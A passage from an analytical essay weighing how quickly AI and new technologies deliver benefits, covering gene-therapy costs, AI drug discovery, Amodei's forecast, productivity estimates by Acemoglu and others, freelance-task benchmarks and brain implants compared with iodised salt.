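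The American list price is $2.2 million. About 100,000 Americans have sickle-cell disease, so treating all of them at that price would cost about $220 billion. By mid-2025, a year and a half after approval, the manufacturer had reported only 29 patients treated outside trials. Each patient needs months of preparation and a hospital that can perform transplants. Most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where such hospitals are rare.

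Editing cells inside the body could avoid the transplant. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ the first gene-editing treatment designed for a single patient. He had a rare mutation that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills in infancy. Lipid nanoparticles carried mRNA for a gene editor and a guide RNA that matched his mutation. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

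The team designed, made and tested the treatment in about six months, largely because the delivery system already existed. A treatment for another child's liver mutation could reuse most of this one and change the guide. American regulators have since proposed to approve such treatments on evidence from a few patients if the mechanism is clear. But KJ is one patient, and nobody has measured how many of his liver cells the treatment changed. His doctors put its cost close to that of a liver transplant, about $800,000, even though companies had contributed some of the work. Lipid nanoparticles also collect naturally in the liver, so brain or muscle diseases will be harder to treat this way.

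### What AI speeds up in drug development

A drug developer chooses a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and then looks for a molecule that affects it. The developer tests promising molecules in cells and animals, and then in people. Phase 1 trials mainly examine safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it in large groups. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the time estimates below in 2010.

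| Stage | Typical time | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | 4.5 years | Much faster in the best cases |
| Final laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | Some help with predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | More drugs pass, but trials take as long |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | No clear improvement |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | Too few results to judge |
| Approval | 1.5 years | Some help with documents |

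Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Getting from target to molecule took 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. If testing and approval take the usual nine years, AI will have cut the total from 13.5 years to 10.5, and finding the molecule even faster could save at most another 18 months.

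AI could help more by choosing drugs that succeed. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in general. But only four of ten had passed Phase 2, which is about average. So AI seems good at designing safe molecules, but it hasn't yet been shown to choose better targets.

By Paul and colleagues' figures, 54% of drugs pass Phase 1. Of the drugs that reach each later stage, 34% pass Phase 2, 70% pass Phase 3 and 91% win approval, so about 12% of the drugs that enter trials are approved. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate to 88% would increase that share to 19%, and also doubling the Phase 2 pass rate would increase it to 38%.

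### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He defines powerful AI as more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. He has a commercial interest in AI, but readers can assess his argument without relying on his honesty.

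He thinks a few discoveries, such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, drive most progress in biology. Talented people make such discoveries about once a year, he estimates, and could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Millions of AI biologists, directing laboratory robots and human assistants, might make such discoveries ten times as often.

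The history of mRNA vaccines partly supports him. An AI might have revived the abandoned experiments of 1978 much sooner. But it would still have had to test hundreds of fats in animals, and those tests produced the two-thousandfold improvement.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals can only grow so fast, that useful data may be scarce, that some systems are too complex to predict, and that laws and people slow progress. This is why he expects a century of progress in ten years rather than one. He thinks intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around most of these limits, for example through better simulations and laboratory methods.

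Researchers who need eight years to test a drug can still test ten times as many drugs at once. Progress could therefore be ten times faster even with slow trials, though most of the benefits would arrive late in Amodei's ten years or after them. But more trials would need more patients. About 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial, so ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70%.

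Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only a ninth as many patients. Pfizer's covid vaccine trial had a clear result within months, with 162 covid cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. But that trial was also fast because covid was spreading quickly and symptoms appeared within days. A trial of a drug that prevents dementia has to wait years for enough people to develop it, however good the drug is.

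*Data.* AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over fifty years. No comparable collection shows how human bodies respond to drugs. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten or a hundred times as many molecules. AI biologists could design better tests, but they would need results from patients to confirm the improvement.

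*Regulation.* The covid vaccines show that regulators can act quickly, but that speed also depended on an emergency and on governments that paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A drug for a common, less urgent disease won't usually get the same priority or funding.

Amodei's weakest claim is that human lifespans might double to 150 years. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but most of that gain came from preventing early deaths. If half of a population dies at 5 and the other half at 75, life expectancy is 40. Preventing the childhood deaths raises it to 75, even though nobody lives past 75. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing, and no treatment has yet done that in people.

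Apart from this claim, his forecast is a reasonable non-superlative case. It gives a mechanism, the size of the effect and the obstacles. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI that can do a biologist's whole job. The forecast would be wrong if such AI arrived and, five years later, good drugs were entering Phase 2 at nearly the same rate as before.

### Misuse of biology

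The same knowledge can help someone make a disease more dangerous. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing AI tools could design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus. The data needed to train a tool to do so did not exist, and turning a design into a working weapon still took laboratory skill. The academies recommended watching for particular kinds of data and capability, and tightening controls if they appeared.

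Such assessments can become outdated quickly. Six months later, researchers in California announced that AI had written working genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. As a precaution, they had left viruses that infect people out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That uncertainty is enough to justify inexpensive precautions, though it isn't evidence that a novice could succeed.

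The danger can be taken seriously without assuming human extinction. Watson and colleagues estimate from excess deaths that covid had killed about 18 million people by December 2021, even with vaccines. If deliberate misuse had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a pandemic of that size, it would kill an average of 18,000 people a year, and a measure that prevented a quarter of such attacks would save an average of 4,500 lives a year. The probability is invented, and a real estimate would be very uncertain, but officials could use such a calculation to compare the measure with other uses of the same money.

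Available measures include checking who orders synthetic DNA and what they order, restricting access to the most sensitive data, testing AI models before release, and watching for new diseases. Factories that can make vaccines quickly also help, whether a pandemic is deliberate or natural.

### Manufacture and access

Each successful technology here had a mechanism that researchers could demonstrate long before anyone could buy a product based on it.

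| Technology | Early demonstration | First approved medicine | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA in fatty particles | 1978 | 2020 | 42 years |
| Switching genes off with RNA | 1998 | 2018 | 20 years |
| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 2023 | 11 years |

These cases are all successes, so they can't show how often a promising demonstration produces nothing useful. The delays got shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the later technologies used tools that the earlier ones created. AI might shorten such delays further.

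The number of people a treatment reaches after approval matters at least as much. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 94 million of them through measles vaccination. The measles vaccine dates from 1963, costs little and needs no specialist hospital. A treatment that gives 1,000 patients a year 40 extra years of life each adds 40,000 years of life annually, while one that gives ten million patients a year one extra year each adds 10 million, or 250 times as many.

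## Large effects from information technology and cognitive science

Software is much easier to deliver than a measles vaccine, because a company that has trained an AI model can offer it to most of the world the same day. Several researchers who expect AI to have very large effects still think those effects will take decades, because people have to learn what a new tool is good for and then reorganise their work around it.

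### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects and compare it to electricity. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other general-purpose technologies, which most industries can use and keep finding new uses for, rather than as an approaching superintelligence.

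In the slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the long chain of causes from a better model to a changed society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Tools that can do a task, but not reliably |
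| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

The stages can run at very different speeds. A model's ability to pass the bar exam shows little about whether it is useful to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. By Narayanan's figures, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy rises by 0.125% to 0.875%, the range he gives.

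This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor have written little about recursive self-improvement. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Suppose a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, one to turn into a product, two for people to learn and fifteen for organisations and laws to absorb. If machines invented it in a week, the whole process would still take about 18 years instead of 20. Even Cunningham and colleagues, who model self-sustaining acceleration, think politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially.

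The argument holds only if those fifteen years don't get shorter. Sometimes they won't. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of the delay have become obvious, and better AI won't speed up its replacement. But a company can hire a freelancer over the internet without reorganising itself first. If AI could do a freelancer's whole job, from reading the brief to delivering the result, the company could hire the AI in the same way, and better capabilities would shorten the later stages too.

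Narayanan and Kapoor also make their thesis hard to test. They say many readers find it almost tautological, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. But they do make some predictions that could fail. They told the group behind *AI 2027* that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

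### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to institutions rather than to machines. In their view, markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are technologies for handling more information than any one person could, and they all do it by simplifying. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises, and a plumber on another continent uses less of it without hearing of the mine. Similarly, a tax office records only a few facts about a family on a form.

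Farrell and Shalizi call a simplified summary of this kind a coarse-graining. They describe a language model as a coarse-graining of a huge amount of text, and say people can use the model through ordinary language. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats large models mainly as a way for people to use what others have learned.

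The effects could still be very large. Farrell and Shalizi think AI may turn out to be comparable to markets and bureaucracies. They date the real singularity to the Industrial Revolution, when steam and electric power transformed production, but only alongside new ways of coordinating huge numbers of strangers.

Their comparison helps identify who might lose. Developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare cases in return for better ones in common cases. Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have unusual circumstances. A model that decides 99% of the ordinary cases correctly but only 60% of the unusual ones is right 97% of the time, but two-thirds of its mistakes affect the 5% of applicants with unusual circumstances.

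Farrell and Shalizi don't estimate how large these effects will be or when they will happen. They think the consequences are impossible to predict and that researchers should map them as they happen. Their account is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting. The proofs of 2026 also don't fit their account well, because no human had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to pass on. A defender could reply that universities and markets have always produced things that none of their members knew beforehand.

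### How electricity changed factories

The electric motor is the standard example of a general-purpose technology whose benefits came late. Power stations began supplying New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

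The big gains came after engineers gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required new factories, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) summarises him as concluding that decades of complementary investment were needed.

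Measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their manager moves ten of them to planning a new layout. Output drops to 90, and measured productivity falls 10% because the plan doesn't count as output. Once the new layout is ready, the same 100 workers make 130 units. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve.

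Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, so access to it has spread far faster than electric power did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. But a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be doing what the early factory owners did when they kept their shafts.

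### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied four numbers:

Productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

With his figures, this is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66% over ten years.

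Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20% of work, but that automation would be profitable within the decade for only 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. In those tasks, he estimated, AI would cut labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up a little over half of the total cost. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision. The 27% is the average of two early results, a 14% productivity gain in a call centre and a 40% cut in the time people needed for writing tasks. He expected GDP to rise somewhat more than productivity, because firms would also invest more.

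MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets these inputs beside those of two later papers that use similar formulas.

| Estimate | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
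| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, got an answer ten times as large as Acemoglu's from the same formula. They tripled the first input, roughly doubled the second and raised the third by half. No single change explains the gap. Raising only the cost saving to 40%, for example, would have made Acemoglu's answer 0.98%.

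The newest figures come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute. It gives cost savings on a logarithmic scale, where 80% means a task becomes about 55% cheaper. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of all tasks by 2030, close to Acemoglu's 4.6%. The gain is about the same as his but arrives in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in that scenario is 32% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12%.

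Other high estimates come mainly from larger time savings. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with some that Anthropic used in January 2026. Both sets cover just under a fifth of the wage bill. But in the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure, AI made tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude suggested 9 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic arrived at 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for Claude's failures and for new bottlenecks. It did not ask which tasks were worth automating, reasoning that people who use Claude for a task have already judged it worthwhile. But people also tend to choose tasks that Claude is good at, so the speed-ups probably don't apply to the rest of their work.

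*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches 20% over a decade by multiplying about a fifth of all work by a labour share of 57% and a productivity gain of 175%. A productivity gain nearly equals the resulting cost saving when the gain is small, but not when it is large. Someone who becomes 175% more productive finishes a task in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% instead of 175% would lower the estimate to about 7%, or perhaps 12% if the economy shifted towards the tasks that had become cheaper.

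Acemoglu still held to his forecast in the autumn of 2026. According to Inc. Russia, he accepts that models have improved faster than he expected, but sees few applications that companies can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* reports that he expects AI to take over about 5% of work in ten years and GDP to rise by about 1.5%, figures he calls a guesstimate.

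His formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out new medicines, new products and AI speeding up AI research, so no choice of inputs could make it produce explosive growth. Its result is best read as an estimate of one effect of AI, and the others could be larger.

### The productivity statistics

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth over the latest four quarters at 2.1%. The 3.6% in its title is growth in a single quarter, scaled up to a yearly rate. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

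AI probably didn't cause that improvement, since growth was fastest in 2024 and then slowed while AI spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement probably reflects factors older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

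Executives report much the same. In a survey that the economist Nicholas Bloom presented in February 2026, 78% of firms used some form of AI, but 91% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years (summarised in Princeton, 2026). Working from hours of use and time saved, The Economist roughly estimated the productivity gain at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over a year, and called even this almost certainly too generous (reprinted in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*).

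Brynjolfsson disagreed. In February 2026 he estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, and argued that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest phase. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that spending on data centres could account for much of the GDP growth he cited. The later official figure of 2.3% further weakens his case. aleximas, who had previously found no signs of AI in the national figures, also saw some in an upward revision that spring, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*.

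These data are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In November officials revised the growth rate for a single quarter by 0.7 points, ten times as much. The data are precise enough to test the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI adds an average of 2.1 points a year. If American productivity is still growing at about 2% a year in 2029, that scenario will have been wrong.

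Most forecasts fall somewhere in between. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2%. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 5% larger after a decade.

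### Freelance projects and software flaws

Two other measurements from 2026 are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

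A rise like that can quickly make a tool worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $80, including someone's time to check it. A client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, 100 projects cost about $66,500, more than the $60,000 that freelancers alone would charge. At 41.3%, they cost about $43,200, so the client saves 28% without redesigning anything.

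So the index casts doubt on the claim that the gap between an impressive model and a useful product closes slowly. It also suggests that Acemoglu's second input, the share of exposed work worth automating, may be out of date for this kind of work. But the index doesn't measure how many clients have switched to AI, and freelance projects, unlike most jobs, have a written brief and a clear end.

AI has already affected software security outside the laboratory. By mid-November 2026, the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

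The steady share shows that attackers haven't exploited most of the newly discovered flaws. But on these figures, they exploited about twice as many as the year before, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws and 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700.

Repairing software flaws takes longer than finding them with AI. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An AI can find a flaw in minutes, but a maintainer still has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it.

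The evidence for slow adoption therefore comes mostly from whole firms and economies, while the evidence against it comes mostly from work that one person can hand to an AI without asking permission. If this difference determines how quickly AI is adopted, programming and freelance work should change first, and hospitals and government departments much later. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right that adoption will be slow in most of the economy, but wrong about an important part of it.

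### Brain implants and iodised salt

The gap between what a technology can do and how many people it reaches is even wider in cognitive science. A brain-computer interface records the activity of brain cells and turns it into commands for a machine. For a speech interface, surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw. The patient tries to say a sentence, a neural network maps the recorded activity to sounds, and a language model selects the most likely words.

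| Study | Participant | Vocabulary | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 | Man with a spinal injury, imagining handwriting | Any letters | 90 characters a minute | 6% of characters |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with motor neurone disease | 125,000 words | 62 words a minute | 24% of words |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Woman paralysed by a stroke | 1,024 words | 78 words a minute | 25% of words |
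| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Man with motor neurone disease | 125,000 words | About 32 words a minute | 2.5% of words |

Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The man in the 2024 study spoke more slowly than the two women, but he could rely on the system's output, and he used the system for more than 248 hours over eight months.

The fastest rate Nordmann mentioned, from 2006, was about five letters a minute. Sixty-two words a minute is about 300 letters, or 60 times as many. He argued that such progress would require knowing far more about how thoughts relate to processes in the brain. Engineers largely avoided that problem by decoding attempted mouth movements instead of thoughts, and by letting a neural network learn the connection from examples. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying, but with a large vocabulary they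 got at least a quarter of the words wrong.

A 2024 review counted only 67 people who had taken part in trials of implanted interfaces by the end of 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants by January 2026, many of whom use their implants to control a computer cursor. Another company, Paradromics, received permission in November 2025 to begin an American trial of a speech implant.

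The European group of 2004 wanted every new technology compared with low-tech alternatives. One such alternative is adding iodine to salt, which is among the most effective ways to improve human cognition. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a child's brain requires to develop, both before and after birth. Local food contains little iodine in places where the soil contains little. Salt producers can make up the shortage for about five cents per person a year.

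Bougma and colleagues reviewed studies of young children in 2013 and found that those with too little iodine scored about 7 to 10 IQ points lower than those with enough. Many of the studies compared different communities, which may also have differed in wealth or schooling. James Feyrer and colleagues made a sharper comparison using the introduction of iodised salt in the United States in 1924. Children born just afterwards in iodine-poor areas should have gained more than those born in iodine-rich areas. They estimated that IQ rose by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. The exact size is uncertain because they had no individual test scores and had to infer the gain from which branch of the army wartime recruits joined.

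Iodine supplementation also has limits and risks. A trial in India and Thailand gave supplements to pregnant women who were at most mildly deficient, and found no benefit to their children's development at age five or six. In the United States, deaths from thyroid disease rose for some years after iodised salt arrived, mostly among older people whose bodies had adapted to iodine deficiency.

Nearly nine in ten households worldwide, about 7 billion people, now use iodised salt. Many would have had enough iodine anyway, but the number who benefit is still millions of times larger than the number with brain implants.

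The main reason is that nearly everyone already ate salt. A government can cover most of a country by regulating its salt producers, and people get the iodine without a diagnosis, an operation or any change of habit. An implant needs a neurosurgeon, a decoder trained on the patient's own brain signals and technicians to keep it working. If all that cost $100,000 for one patient, the same money would pay to iodise salt for 2 million people for a year.

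Implants can spread once surgeons, insurers and manufacturers have made them routine. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, but that took about half a century of development and use. Iodine protects a developing brain from harm, but it can't let someone who has lost his speech talk to his family again, as a speech implant does. Forecasters will rank iodised salt higher if they add up benefits across a population, and the implant higher if they consider only the most impressive demonstration.
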